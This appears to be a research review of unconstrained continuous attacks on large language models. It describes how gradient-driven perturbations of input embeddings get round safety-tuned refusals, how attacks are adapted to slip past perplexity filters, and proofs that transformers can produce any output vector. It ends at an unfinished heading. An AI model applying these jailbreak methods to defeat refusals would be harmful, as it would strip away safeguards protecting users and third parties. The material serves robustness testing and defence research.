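# Robustness of Large Language Models to Unconstrained Continuous Attacks, and How to Test It

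## What an unconstrained continuous attack is

A large language model is a neural network that developers train on a huge body of writing to predict what comes next. They then train it further to answer requests and refuse harmful ones. An unconstrained continuous attack is a way to test or defeat that refusal. The model turns each word into a list of numbers, and the attacker changes those numbers directly, rather than rewording the request, as far as necessary until the model answers. Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues proposed the attack in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (2023) as a threat to chat models whose weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) anyone can download.

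### From a request to an answer

Suppose someone asks a chatbot for instructions on breaking into a house. The chat software adds the request to a longer prompt that includes the developer's standing instructions, then splits the whole prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens for the two open-weight models. Each token has a row in a table of numbers learned in training. This row is the token's embedding, and the rest of the network receives only these embeddings.

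From here on there is no text, only a sequence of vectors. They pass through a stack of layers (24 in the smaller gpt-oss model and 36 in the larger, according to *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models), and in each layer every position takes in information from the positions before it. After the last layer comes a probability for every token in the vocabulary to be the next one. The software picks a token, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again, until the answer is complete. The probability of a whole answer y, made of tokens y_1 to y_m, is the product of these steps:

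p(y | prompt) = p(y_1 | prompt) · p(y_2 | prompt, y_1) · … · p(y_m | prompt, y_1 … y_(m−1))

The attack is possible because the layers in this pipeline can process any vector of the right length, even though the vocabulary restricts what a person can type.

A freshly pretrained model has no particular tendency to refuse. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, gave 330 harmful instructions to the pretrained Llama-2-7B, and 68.6 per cent of its outputs were harmful. The chat version produced no harmful outputs. The difference comes from safety tuning, in which developers train the model on refusals that people have written and then reward the kinds of answer that people prefer. The resulting refusals are very similar to one another. Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with one of two stock phrases in 96.1 per cent of cases.

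After a harmful request, this kind of tuning makes the tokens that begin a refusal likely and those that begin a compliant answer unlikely. An attacker who has the model's weights can calculate how to reverse this.

The attack uses the same gradient calculation that developers use for training. A gradient gives, for each number in a system, the direction and rate at which some measure of error changes when that number moves a little. Training uses it to adjust the weights. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, instead held the weights of image classifiers fixed and took the gradient with respect to the input. They then moved every pixel by the same small amount ε, up or down according to the sign of its gradient, and the classifiers got most images wrong. They argued that many tiny changes add up to a large one, because in a linear function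 with n inputs and weights of average size m, such a step shifts the output by εmn. The signed step works whether or not this explains the weakness of deep networks, which is disputed. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that networks behave less linearly in the attack direction than in random directions.

Someone typing prompts into a chatbot learns from each attempt only whether it refused, while a single gradient calculation gives an attacker the direction in which to change every number in the input.

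### The attack as an optimisation problem

Feeding a language model vectors that stand for no word began as a harmless way to adapt one large model to many tasks without retraining it each time. In *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) froze all the model's weights, put extra vectors in front of the embedded request, and trained only those vectors to make the correct answers probable. These vectors are called soft tokens, and together they form a soft prompt. In T5-XXL, a model with 11 billion weights, each soft token is 4,096 numbers, so five come to 20,480. With a model of that size, a soft prompt matched the results of retraining the whole model on a set of language-understanding tasks.

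The attack keeps the machinery and replaces the correct answer with one that the model would normally refuse to give. Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Prompt Threats*, write each step as

e_adv(t+1) = e_adv(t) − α · sign( ∇L( F( e || e_adv(t) ), y ) )

where

- e is the sequence of embeddings of the request, which stays as it is;
- e_adv is the set of attacked vectors, one, five or twenty of them in their experiments, and t counts the steps;
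- || joins the two sequences, so that the attacked vectors follow the request;
- F is the model with its weights frozen, and its output is the predicted probabilities;
- y is the target response, the text that the attacker wants to make likely;
- L is the cross-entropy loss, in effect minus the logarithm of the probability of y, which is zero when y is certain and grows as y becomes less likely;
- ∇L is the gradient of that loss with respect to the attacked vectors, and sign keeps only the plus or minus of each entry;
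- α is the step size, 0.001 in their experiments.

The gradient points towards higher loss, so the minus sign moves each step towards lower loss. The 2023 paper prints a plus sign, although it also describes minimising the loss. It also adds the perturbation to existing embeddings, whereas the later paper appends new vectors. Each step updates all the attacked vectors at once and changes every number in them by exactly α, regardless of the gradient's size. Schwinn and colleagues tried five optimisers and found this one the most stable. They did not optimise the embeddings of the request because doing so risked fitting the target so closely that the quality of the text suffered.

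The attack is "unconstrained" because the test sets no explicit limit on how far the vectors may move, and nothing in the formula pulls them back towards their starting point or any real token. The number and size of the steps still limit the movement. For harmful requests, the attack takes 200 steps of 0.001, so no single number in a vector can change by more than 0.2.

The target y is usually only the opening of an answer, which agrees to help and repeats the request. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) explain this choice in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. A complete harmful answer would be a poor target because it prescribes one wording when many would work, and it fits only one request. A single agreeing word, such as "sure", is too little because an attack could make it likely by getting the model to drop the request and tell a joke. Repeating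 the request in the target keeps the model on the subject.

Qi and colleagues have the best evidence for why the rest of a harmful answer follows from its first few tokens. They compared tuned and untuned models token by token on harmful answers and found that the two differed mainly over the first few tokens, after which their predictions were much the same. When they supplied the first few tokens of a harmful answer, the share of harmful completions from the tuned models rose from near zero to over 50 per cent. Conversely, an untuned Llama-2-7B made to start with an apology and a refusal produced harmful text in only 2.1 per cent of cases. They trace this pattern to the training data. People rarely write examples that start to comply and then refuse, and a model that always opens with a refusal rarely starts to comply while it is learning from rewards.

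These were 7-billion-parameter models from 2023 and 2024. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes the pattern as a known property of current models, but it also presents a model trained to assess the request before it answers. In that model, the effect of tuning spreads over the assessment, so an agreeing opening might have much less influence on the rest of the response.

In *Adaptive Prompt Embedding Optimization for LLM Jailbreaking*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) state that their target opening only steers the search, and that an attack succeeds if the model provides the harmful information, whether or not the target phrase appears. The usual summary figure is the attack success rate, the share of test requests on which a person or program judges that the attack worked. This rate depends a good deal on how successes are counted. When Schwinn and colleagues attacked Llama 2 with twenty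 vectors, they got 68.5 per cent by checking only when the target first appeared, and 100 per cent by accepting a success at any point they checked during the optimisation.

The formula above produces a separate e_adv for each request, which makes it an individual attack. A universal attack looks for one set of vectors that works on many requests, by minimising the average loss over all N of them:

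minimise over e_adv: (1/N) · Σ L( F( e_i || e_adv ), y_i )

A universal attack should be tested on requests that were not used to optimise it. If it works on those, the attacker has found a nearly general way to turn off refusal and can reuse it without further optimisation. An individual attack, which is optimised for a single request, shows only that the model can be made to answer that request.

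### Text search and hidden layers

A text attack aims at the same kind of target but must end in a string that someone could type, which makes the search far harder. A continuous attack can move an embedding by a thousandth, but a text attack has to replace one token with another some distance away, and the gradient is an unreliable guide over that distance. With the gpt-oss vocabulary, a string of twenty tokens has about 10^106 possible values. Zou and colleagues used the gradient to shortlist 256 replacements for each position, ran the model on 512 randomly chosen swaps from the shortlists, kept the best, and repeated this 500 times, which makes 256,000 candidate strings for one attack. Two earlier gradient-based methods, given the same twenty tokens and 500 steps, never got the model to produce the exact target string. The continuous attack of Schwinn and colleagues in 2023 needed 8.8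 forward and backward passes on average to make Llama-2-7b-chat produce the target opening.

An attacker can also alter the hidden activations, the vectors that pass between layers, instead of the input embeddings. *Uncovering Safety Risks of Large Language Models through Concept Activation Vector* (2024) does this by adding a chosen direction at an intermediate layer so that the model no longer represents a request as malicious. The terms can be misleading. That paper also calls its hidden vectors "embeddings", while the "multi-layer attack" in *Soft Prompt Threats* perturbs only the input and then reads text out of the intermediate layers. The boundary between input embeddings and other vectors can also be unclear. MANCELLE-3B, the model in *Steerable by Design* (2026), has 15 vectors for each soft token, and an attack on all 15 did its damage through the additional ones, called value embeddings.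 Here "continuous attack" means an attack on input embeddings unless the text names another layer.

### Who can run it, and why

A threat model specifies what the attacker can access, what the attacker can change and what the attacker wants. In 2023, Schwinn and colleagues wrote that a threat model for language models should specify whether a system prompt precedes the request, which part of the input the attacker controls and how many tokens of it, whether images or sound are allowed, what output counts as success, and whether the attack works on text or on embeddings. They warned that small differences on these points can change results substantially. Li and colleagues assume access that is typical for the continuous attack. Their attacker has the tokenizer, the embedding table and the gradients at the input, and can run the model but leaves its weights unchanged.

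Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has all of that. Hardware is not a major obstacle either, since the smaller gpt-oss model runs on a device with 16 GB of memory, though computing gradients takes more. A user of a closed chatbot lacks all of it and cannot insert a vector, because the service accepts typed text and looks up the embeddings itself. The user also cannot prepare the vectors on an open model and use them on the closed one, because different models have different embedding spaces. The developer of a closed model can run the attack in-house.

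Developers have two reasons to use continuous attacks, even if no outsider could do the same. First, these attacks need less computation than text search, which *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (2024) rejects as too computationally demanding to repeat throughout training. It uses small continuous attacks instead. Second, typed prompts are a poor way to find the worst a model can do. Testers cannot try every prompt, so the worst behaviour they find is only a lower bound on the worst possible, as *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) argues. The same paper reports that the success of some attacks on a model's internals correlates with the success of input attacks that the testers had held back.

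Every typed prompt becomes a sequence of embeddings, so a model that withstood every possible sequence would withstand every prompt. But a model that fails on embeddings that no text produces may still withstand every typed prompt.

No test tries every sequence, however, so when an attack fails, the model may be robust, or the search may have been too weak or too short. Schwinn and colleagues recall that in older research on image classifiers, later evaluations broke most of the proposed defences, often with standard attacks that were already available when the defence came out. The problem remains in *Steerable by Design*, which ran its soft-prompt attack for 64 steps. At the last step, the loss was still falling for every method compared. It had fallen much further for the rival methods than for the paper's own, which the paper takes as a sign that more steps would hurt the rivals more.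 That may well be right, but the scores at step 64 come from an unfinished search. Any report that a model withstood such an attack therefore has to establish both that the model resists and that the test would have shown it if the model did not.

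## Why text has no natural limit on perturbation size

Researchers who test an image classifier normally state how far the attacker may change each picture, and people can see roughly what that limit means by looking at the picture. Prompt embeddings have no comparable limit. Testers can still choose one, but their choice affects what the result means.

### What the limit means for images

A digital image is a list of pixel values. Each value lies in a fixed range, which researchers usually rescale to run from 0 to 1. The attacker adds a change δ to the image x, and a norm turns that list of changes into one length:

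||δ||_p = (|δ_1|^p + … + |δ_d|^p)^(1/p)

With p = 2 this is ordinary straight-line distance. As p grows without end, the norm becomes the largest change to any single pixel, written ℓ∞. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* gives the usual rule for images, in which ε is the perturbation budget:

T(x) = { δ : ||δ||_p ≤ ε and x + δ ∈ [0,1]^d }

Under the ℓ∞ norm with ε = 0.03, no pixel changes by more than 3 per cent of its range, and few people would notice. With ε = 1, the attacker can turn any picture into any other, so a budget that large no longer tests robustness. If the attacker replaces a photograph of a cat with one of a dog, a classifier that answers "dog" is correct.

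Even for images, ℓp norms match human perception only loosely. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, point out that shifting an image sideways by one pixel is barely visible but produces a large change in any ℓp norm. Two altered images can also be the same ℓ2 distance from the original even though one looks untouched and the other ruined, so a larger ε does not fix the mismatch. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product whose attackers would need to make changes nobody could notice, and found none. Still, Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, credit the shared ℓp limit with much of the progress on robust image models, because it let researchers compare their defences.

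### What fails for embeddings

*Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* carries the rule over to a prompt of n tokens, each with an embedding of k numbers. The change to token i is δ_i, and

T(x) = { δ : ||δ_i||_p ≤ ε for every i, and x + δ ∈ R^(n×k) }

The condition at the end doesn't limit the perturbation for text. For images it kept every pixel between 0 and 1, but R^(n×k) contains every n×k matrix of real numbers, so without ε the perturbation can be arbitrarily large. The limit ε also applies to each token separately, so a whole prompt can move by up to ε√n in the ℓ2 norm. A prompt of 100 tokens can therefore move ten times as far as a single token.

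ε also has no natural unit, because embedding lengths differ greatly between models. *Traveling Words* (2023), a study of the geometry of language models, measured an average length of 3.959 in a model whose embeddings have 768 numbers each, and the length varied from token to token. *LatentLens* (2026) examined the vectors that represent parts of an image in language models connected to an image system. The numbers in the largest of these vectors were about 100 times smaller for OLMo-7B than for LLaMA3-8B and Qwen2-7B. This evidence is indirect because these are image vectors, not word embeddings, but training had apparently fitted their scale to the language model that receives them. A change of 0.1 might therefore be trivial in one model and very large in another.

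The usual remedy is to set ε as a fraction of the average length of the model's embeddings (5 to 10 per cent in that paper's training runs). This makes the limit comparable between models, but the choice of fraction is still arbitrary.

Suppose a model had three words, each with an embedding of two numbers:

- cat (1.0, 0.2)
- dog (0.9, 0.5)
- car (−0.3, 1.0)

Their lengths are 1.02, 1.03 and 1.04, with a mean of about 1.03. A limit of 10 per cent of the mean allows a change of 0.103. The distance from cat to dog is √(0.1² + 0.3²) = 0.316, and the distance from cat to car is √(1.3² + 0.8²), or about 1.53. So an attacker who starts at cat and stays within the limit can reach only points that match no word in the vocabulary, apart from cat itself.

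An image perturbed within a small norm bound is still an image, which a person can look at and judge. Perturbing word embeddings within a small bound instead produces points that don't correspond to any word. For example, the point halfway between "cat" and "car" is (0.35, 0.6). It isn't a mixture of a cat and a car in any sense a reader could check, and its nearest word is "dog".

A larger limit does not help. At 0.32, the circle around "cat" includes "dog", so a permitted change can turn "Is this medicine safe for my cat?" into a question about a dog, with a different answer. No radius separates the changes that preserve meaning from those that alter it. Adding the word "not" can reverse an instruction, and a limit on how far each existing token moves doesn't account for added words.

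### Distances in real models

Real embeddings have thousands of numbers, and the gaps between tokens are wide. *LLaCO* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured the input embeddings of eight pretrained language models and found that, in every model, more than 94 per cent of token pairs had a cosine similarity between −0.1 and 0.1. Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles, so nearly all pairs of tokens are close to perpendicular. If the embeddings of two such tokens have the same length, the distance between them is 1.34 to 1.48 times that length.

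Each token also has a few closer neighbours with related meanings. But a change of 10 per cent can turn one token's embedding into another of equal length only if their cosine similarity is at least 0.995, and can move it halfway there only if the similarity is at least 0.98. The toy example therefore holds in real models, except for near-duplicate tokens. Apart from those, a limit of this size excludes every change of wording and allows only vectors that no one can type. Only experiments can show whether a model that withstands those vectors also withstands attacks in text.

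The same measurements show that a perturbation's size is a poor guide to its effect unless its direction is also known. Jia and colleagues added random noise to a token's embedding, then found the vocabulary token whose embedding was closest in direction to the result. The original token was still the closest match half of the time when the noise was 14.2 times as long as the original embedding.

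Random noise in 4,096 dimensions spreads over all of them, so the part along any one token's direction is typically 1/√4096 = 1/64 of the noise's length. Among about 130,000 other tokens, the largest such part is around 4.44 times the typical one. The noise therefore has to be about 64/4.44 = 14.4 times the length of the embedding before the noisy embedding matches another token as strongly as its own, which is close to the measured figure. An attacker can turn the embedding into that of a perpendicular token of the same length with a change of only 1.41 times that length. A random change ten times as large can therefore have less effect than a chosen one, so withstanding random noise of a given size doesn't show that a model can resist an attack of that size.

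Even which word is nearest depends on how distance is measured. Jia and colleagues show that straight-line distance becomes unreliable when a vector shrinks, because shorter embeddings end up closer to it than the right one. Among the toy words, if the attacker shrinks dog to less than a sixth of its length, the nearest word by straight-line distance becomes cat, although the vector still points exactly towards dog.

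The network can also make two changes of equal size at the input very unequal by the time a layer processes them. *Traveling Words* examines layer normalisation, a step that rescales each vector to a standard length, which is 27.7 in the model whose embeddings have an average length of 3.959. The step hardly alters the direction of the embeddings. A small sideways change therefore becomes about seven times as large, while a change that only lengthens the vector disappears.

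### The limit inside an "unconstrained" attack

Schwinn and colleagues left out a limit in 2024 because they were after the worst output that the model could give, but the number and size of their steps still bound the distance. After T signed steps of size α, no coordinate has moved by more than αT, and for a vector with D coordinates this gives

||δ_i||_2 ≤ √(D · (αT)²) = αT√D

With their step size of 0.001 and D = 4,096, the 100 steps of their unlearning tests can move each coordinate by at most 0.1 and the whole vector by at most 6.4. The 200 steps they used for harmful requests can move the whole vector by at most 12.8. The model gave the agreeing opening after nine steps on average, and nine steps can move a vector with D = 4,096 by at most 0.58.

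The region within reach is a cube centred on the starting point. The attack gets the full 6.4 away only if each coordinate keeps moving in the same direction at every step, which takes it to a corner. It can change any single coordinate by at most 0.1, so it cannot reach a vector that differs from the starting point by 0.2 in just one coordinate, even though that vector is much closer than the corner.

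Whether 6.4 is large depends on how long the embeddings are. In the model from *Traveling Words*, whose embeddings have 768 numbers each, 100 steps of 0.001 could move a vector by at most 2.77, or 70 per cent of the average embedding length. In a model of the same width with embeddings a hundred times shorter, the same settings would allow a move of 70 average lengths. Someone could fairly call both tests unconstrained, even though the second allows perturbations a hundred times larger relative to the embeddings.

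This matters little when the attack succeeds, since the model has failed wherever the vector ended up. When the attack fails, the result covers only the part of the cube that the search explored. A report of a failed attack should therefore give the step size, the number of steps, the width of the embeddings, their average length and the starting point.

Whether a size limit is useful also depends on where the attacked vectors start. If an attack changes the request's own embeddings, a limit keeps them close to the request. The 2024 attack instead changes extra vectors that start as filler, so a limit would only keep them close to the filler, whose meaning doesn't need to be preserved.

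The formula works only because each step uses the sign of the gradient. In Schwinn and colleagues' 2023 experiments, attacks that used the raw gradient also succeeded but took about ten times as many iterations. How far these attacks can move depends on the size of the gradients, so it can't be calculated in advance. The 2024 paper also leaves to future work whether more robust models require larger perturbations. Until that link is established, the distance an attack travels is not yet a measure of the model's robustness.

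### Counting vectors or edits

Testers can also limit how many vectors the attacker controls. This limit is easy to state, but it doesn't restrict what each vector contains. Twenty soft tokens therefore give the attacker much more freedom than twenty text tokens, which must come from the vocabulary.

More vectors do not always make the attack stronger in practice. When Schwinn and colleagues attacked Llama 2 one request at a time, twenty vectors succeeded more often than one. But in a universal attack on Vicuna, another chat model, the success rate at the last step was 87.1 per cent with five vectors and 71.2 per cent with twenty. Gilmer and colleagues call it "hardness inversion" when a strictly stronger attacker does worse, and they take it as a sign that the evaluation is incomplete. The Vicuna result doesn't fit this definition exactly, because the fifteen extra vectors stay in the prompt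 and the attacker can't simply ignore them. Still, it suggests that the optimiser made poor use of the larger budget.

For text attacks, the corresponding limit is the number of tokens the attacker may add or replace. This limits how much of the prompt changes but does not measure how much the meaning changes. For example, a limit of one edit allows the attacker to insert "not" but rules out a harmless paraphrase that replaces six words.

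### Limits on fluency

Boreiko and colleagues have the most developed proposal for a text budget, which limits how unusual the text may be. Their measure is perplexity. A perplexity of 100 means that each token was, on average, as surprising as a draw from 100 equally likely ones. Other researchers compute perplexity with a large language model. Boreiko and colleagues instead count how often each token follows another in a collection of a trillion tokens, and estimate

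P(w_n | w_(n−1)) = C(w_(n−1), w_n) / C(w_(n−1))

where C is the number of times that a token or a pair occurs. They add one to each pair's count so that an unseen pair does not get a probability of zero. The perplexity of a window of eight tokens is the geometric mean of 1/P over its seven pairs. They slide this window along the prompt, and the attacker must keep the perplexity below 38,276, a threshold that 99.9 per cent of ordinary text meets.

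They tested five text attacks on ten models from 2023 and 2024, using 300 harmful requests. The filter stopped nearly every prompt from the two attacks that produce gibberish when those attacks were not adapted to it. The researchers then modified all five attacks to stay within the filter's limit. The average success rate of the strongest attack, a random search over the tokens of a suffix, fell only from 89 to 82 per cent. The rate for the gradient search of Zou and colleagues fell from 28 to 24 per cent. The other three attacks, which were designed to produce readable text, had success rates between 10 and 19 per cent under the same limit. A prompt can clearly be fluent enough to pass the filter and still be harmful, so a test that uses only the original attacks would greatly overstate the filter's effectiveness.

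A stricter limit makes the attack less effective, but the provider would also reject many more legitimate prompts. With a threshold that 95 per cent of ordinary text meets, the random search struggled to exceed a 25 per cent success rate on Llama-2-7B.

The measure also depends on the text used to compute the counts, which is officially all English. Boreiko and colleagues translated the 300 requests into other languages. The filter rejected one of the English originals, 37.7 per cent of the French translations and 68.7 per cent of the Finnish ones, but none of the Chinese or Korean. An ordinary request in Finnish will therefore often exceed a budget that an optimised attack in English can stay within.

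Testers can't apply this limit directly to a soft token, because a vector between words never occurs in the collection and so has no count. They have to turn the vector into text first, and the result can depend heavily on how they do it. *Diffusion Language Models for Perplexity-Aware Black-Box Attacks* (Al-Lawati, Eshra and colleagues, 2026) estimates how likely a random prompt is to make a model produce an answer of at least 20,000 tokens. The prompts began as random vectors, which were mapped to text in two ways. One mapping projected each vector at random into embedding space and took the nearest token at each position, while the other passed the vector through a model trained to write text. Claude Sonnet 4.6 appeared about 40 times less likely than GPT-5.4 to produce such a long answer under the random projection, but the two were within a factor of 1.6 under the trained mapping.

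The prompts also differed slightly in length between the two mappings (40 and 47 tokens), so the mapping may not explain the whole gap. Even so, a risk estimated over random vectors depends on the mapping that turns those vectors into prompts as well as on the model.

### Limits on meaning and on computation

For text, the closest equivalent to requiring that an image look the same would be requiring that the meaning stay the same. Gilmer and colleagues describe a rule of this kind, which lets the attacker make any change that preserves the content. It would allow a paraphrase of a prompt but not a prompt that asks for something else. However, a program would have to judge whether two texts mean the same, and if that program is a neural network, attackers can try to fool it too. The rule would also allow many successful text attacks, because Boreiko and colleagues define a jailbreak, a prompt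 that gets round safety tuning, as a rewritten request with the same intent. And the rule can't be applied to attacks that consist of vectors, because there is no text to compare.

In *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, Maloyan (2026) proposes measuring the change in the model's output instead. He argues that methods from image research are hard to transfer because tokens are discrete and the model writes its answer one token at a time. His measure compares the model's next-token probabilities at each step before and after a small change to the input. This quantifies how much the model's behaviour shifts, and the results are comparable across models with different embeddings. But the tester still has to decide which changes to the input are small.

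Computation is easier to measure. Boreiko and colleagues count the arithmetic operations used to produce each attack, a measure that doesn't depend on the hardware. A limit on computation reflects a real constraint on attackers, who have to pay for computing. But it allows any input that a search can find within that limit, however strange.

A limit on compute can also make a defence look stronger than it is. Boreiko and colleagues tested two filters on Llama-2-7B, one based on word pairs and the other on the model's own perplexity. Random search succeeded on 62 per cent of requests against each, but the median attack needed about 4.5 times as much compute against the second filter. A test that stopped at the lower amount of compute would have made the second filter look robust, when it had only slowed the search.

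### Choosing a limit for the attacker in question

Since none of these budgets is the natural one, the choice has to come from the attacker that the test is about. Gilmer and colleagues distinguish five sets of rules for what an attacker may submit:

- a change that nobody can tell from the original;
- a change of any size that preserves the content, as when a pirate crops a pay-per-view boxing match to get it past a copyright filter;
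- any input that looks genuine to a person;
- any input that carries certain content, such as spam that has to deliver its advertisement;
- any input at all, as when a thief tries to unlock a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face.

The scheme was written for classifiers, but it also applies to language models. Someone who types a harmful request into a chatbot doesn't need to deceive a bystander, only to get the model to comply, so the rule for spam fits best, with the added condition that the input must be text. Someone who runs a downloaded model can give it any input, not only text. That attacker is unconstrained, so limiting the perturbation's norm would exclude attacks that are available in practice.

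Researchers disagree, however, about whether a test without limits is useful. Gilmer and colleagues want rules under which neither side always wins, with meaningful restrictions on the attacker. Schwinn and colleagues argued in 2023 for constraints as loose as possible, because a defence built for a narrow set of rules tends to break when someone relaxes them. As an example, they attacked a published defence with a mathematical guarantee, which checked every part of a prompt for a harmful instruction on the assumption that the attacker would leave the instruction in. They replaced the instruction with an innocuous one and used an optimised suffix to get a harmful answer that the defence did not catch.

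Schwinn and colleagues have the better case for testing whether a model can be made to misbehave at all, since any limit might exclude the input that does it. But if the attack succeeds against every model, the test can't rank them, and Gilmer and colleagues are right that it then does little to help a defender choose between defences. A comparison needs a limit, or preferably a range of limits, in units that are comparable across models.

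## Mathematical proofs that any output has an input

Removing the limit on distance helps an attacker only if some input produces the wanted output. A function is surjective if every possible output has at least one input that produces it. For example, x³ is surjective on the real numbers because every real number has a real cube root, but x² is not, because no real number squares to −1.

*On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (Jiang and Haghtalab, 2025, revised 2026) proves that transformers built like GPT-3 are surjective, meaning that every possible output has an input that produces it, if the inputs are freely chosen vectors and the outputs are the vectors that leave the last layer. The proof does not depend on what the model has learned, so it still holds after safety tuning. But it assumes far more control over the model than a chatbot gives its users, and more than most continuous attacks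 use.

### The proof for one layer

The argument needs two parts of the standard transformer design. One is layer normalisation, which rescales a vector x before a layer processes it:

LN(x) = γ ⊙ (x − x̄) / (||x − x̄|| / √d) + β

Here d is the number of entries in x, x̄ is their average, γ and β are vectors of learned numbers, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The other part is the residual connection, which adds the original x back to whatever the layer f computes:

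g(x) = f(LN(x)) + x

The layer f can be an attention step, in which positions exchange information, or a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small network that processes each position separately. The following argument shows that every target y has an input x* with g(x*) = y.

1. Before γ and β come in, the normalised vector always has length √d. LN(x) is therefore never longer than √d·||γ|| + ||β||, however long x is.
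2. f is continuous, which means that a small enough change in its input changes its output only slightly. A continuous function has bounded outputs on a closed ball, so there is a number M that the length of f(LN(x)) never exceeds.
3. Define F(x) = y − f(LN(x)). If some x satisfies F(x) = x, rearranging gives f(LN(x)) + x = y, and this x is the input we want.
4. The length of F(x) is at most M + ||y||. F therefore sends every point in the ball of radius R = M + ||y|| + 1 to a point in the same ball.
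5. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem states that a continuous function from a ball into itself leaves at least one point where it was. That point is x*.

The formula divides by zero when all of a vector's entries are equal. Software implementations avoid this by adding a small constant to the denominator, which keeps the function continuous everywhere, as Brouwer's theorem requires.

The argument is easy to check in one dimension. Layer normalisation makes no sense for a single number, because subtracting the average leaves zero. But the proof works for any normaliser that is continuous and bounded, so tanh can take its place, an S-shaped function with values between −1 and 1. Take

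g(x) = x − 3 tanh(x), with target y = 0.5

Here M = 3, so the radius is 3 + 0.5 + 1 = 4.5, and F(x) = 0.5 + 3 tanh(x). All values of F lie between −2.5 and 3.5, inside the interval from −4.5 to 4.5. F(x) is greater than x at the left end of the interval and less than x at the right end. F is continuous, so it must equal x somewhere in between. One such point is x ≈ 3.494, where 3 tanh(x) ≈ 2.994 and x − 3 tanh(x) = 0.5.

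There are two more solutions, near −0.26 and −2.46. Brouwer's theorem guarantees at least one solution but doesn't show how many there are or how to find them. Applying F repeatedly from 4.5 gives 3.499 and then 3.495, so it converges quickly to a solution. But if we start close to the solution near −0.26, it moves away from that solution.

The residual connection is essential. Without the added x, the function −3 tanh(x) stays between −3 and 3, so no input produces 5. Adding x removes this bound, and an input of about 103 then produces 100.

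### Sequences and whole networks

A prompt of n tokens enters the model as n vectors of d numbers each, which can be joined into one vector of nd numbers. Normalisation keeps the vector at each position bounded, so the joined vector is bounded too. The same argument therefore works in a ball of nd dimensions.

Each block of a GPT-style transformer consists of an attention step and an MLP. Both have normalisation in front and a residual connection around them, which makes them surjective. Any output of the whole network can therefore be traced back to an input. The last step has an input that produces the output, the step before it has an input that produces that one, and so on back to the embeddings.

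Jiang and Haghtalab state their result for networks that are "almost always" surjective. This allows exceptions among the weight settings and among the outputs, as long as the exceptions have zero volume, so a random draw would practically never hit one. They need this allowance for retention, a simplified form of attention. For the design above, the argument holds for every setting of the weights, even if they are all zero, because then g(x) = x and every output is its own input.

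This example makes the theorem less alarming. A carefully tuned chat model and a network that copies its input are both surjective, so we can't use surjectivity to tell a safe model from an unsafe one. Jiang and Haghtalab also distinguish surjectivity from capability, and reply that the models people try to jailbreak are already capable. That is true, but their capability doesn't come from surjectivity.

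### Components that are not surjective on their own

Softmax attention, the standard kind, can lose the property without normalisation and the residual connection. Attention replaces each vector by a weighted average of the vectors up to that position, with weights that depend on how well the vectors match. Consider two positions with one number each, a_1 and a_2, and suppose the layer gives a number less weight the better it matches the current one. With simple weights of this kind, the first output is a_1 itself. If it has to be 0, the second output is

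b_2 = a_2 / (exp(a_2²) + 1)

To make b_2 large, the attacker needs a large a_2, but the attention weight on a_2 then falls much faster than a_2 grows. As a result, b_2 never exceeds about 0.28, so no input produces the pair of outputs (0, 1). The general proof shows that the same effect occurs for a set of model weights with positive volume. Softmax attention alone is therefore not almost always surjective.

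Plain two-layer MLPs aren't guaranteed to have an input for every output either. Their hidden units often use ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. If all the weights from the hidden units to one output are positive, that output can't fall below its bias, a constant the network adds at the end. The output also has a lower limit with GeLU, a smooth relative of ReLU whose lowest value is slightly below zero.

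These results do not suggest a safer design. Jiang and Haghtalab do not claim that a network with unreachable outputs resists attack, because the outputs it can't produce may all be harmless.

### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem assumes that an attacker can set the input vector and read the output vector at every position. But when a chatbot answers, the attacker controls only the prompt, because every later input comes from a token the model itself generated.

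The theorem covers the first token of the answer under some conditions. If the earlier positions stay fixed, the output at the last position of the prompt is still a surjective function of the input there, so an attacker can produce any final-layer vector b by choosing that one input vector. The model gives token i a probability proportional to exp(b · h_i), where h_i is that token's embedding. If h_i · h_i is larger than h_i · h_j for every other token j, the attacker can make token i almost certain by choosing b = λh_i with a large λ.

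Two details of real systems can interfere with this argument. If the chat software adds its own tokens after the attacker's vectors, the attacker no longer chooses the last vector. If the model normalises b once more before computing probabilities, multiplying b by λ has no effect, and the attacker can choose only b's direction. Forcing one output token is also a weak attack, since Zou and colleagues found that a single agreeing word was not a strong enough target.

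The proof also shows where such an input must lie. In a single layer, x* and y differ by f(LN(x*)), whose length is at most M. Across a whole network, these bounds add up to a constant C, so the output at each position is within C of the input at that position. If the target vector is much longer than C, the input that produces it must have nearly the same length and direction. The attacker has then more or less supplied the target as the input, and the residual connections carry it to the output.

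Jiang and Haghtalab apply the same bound to a simplified form of generation, in which a model produces an output vector b_1 after a prompt, takes b_1 as its next input, and produces b_2. Since b_2 is the output at the position where b_1 is the input, the two can't be more than C apart. No prompt can produce a pair further apart, so no model of this design is surjective over two steps.

This negative result, Theorem B.3 in their paper, doesn't show that some text is unreachable. The theorem covers the case where b_1 itself is fed back, whereas ordinary generation feeds back the embedding of a chosen token. Also, two vectors that are close together may still decode to any two tokens if C is large enough. So neither theorem settles whether a chat model can be made to generate every possible text.

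A robot controller is different because it receives a new observation before each action. An attacker who controls the observations can freely choose a new vector at every step, and Jiang and Haghtalab prove that in this setting, almost any sequence of actions has an input that produces it.

### The GPT-2 demonstration

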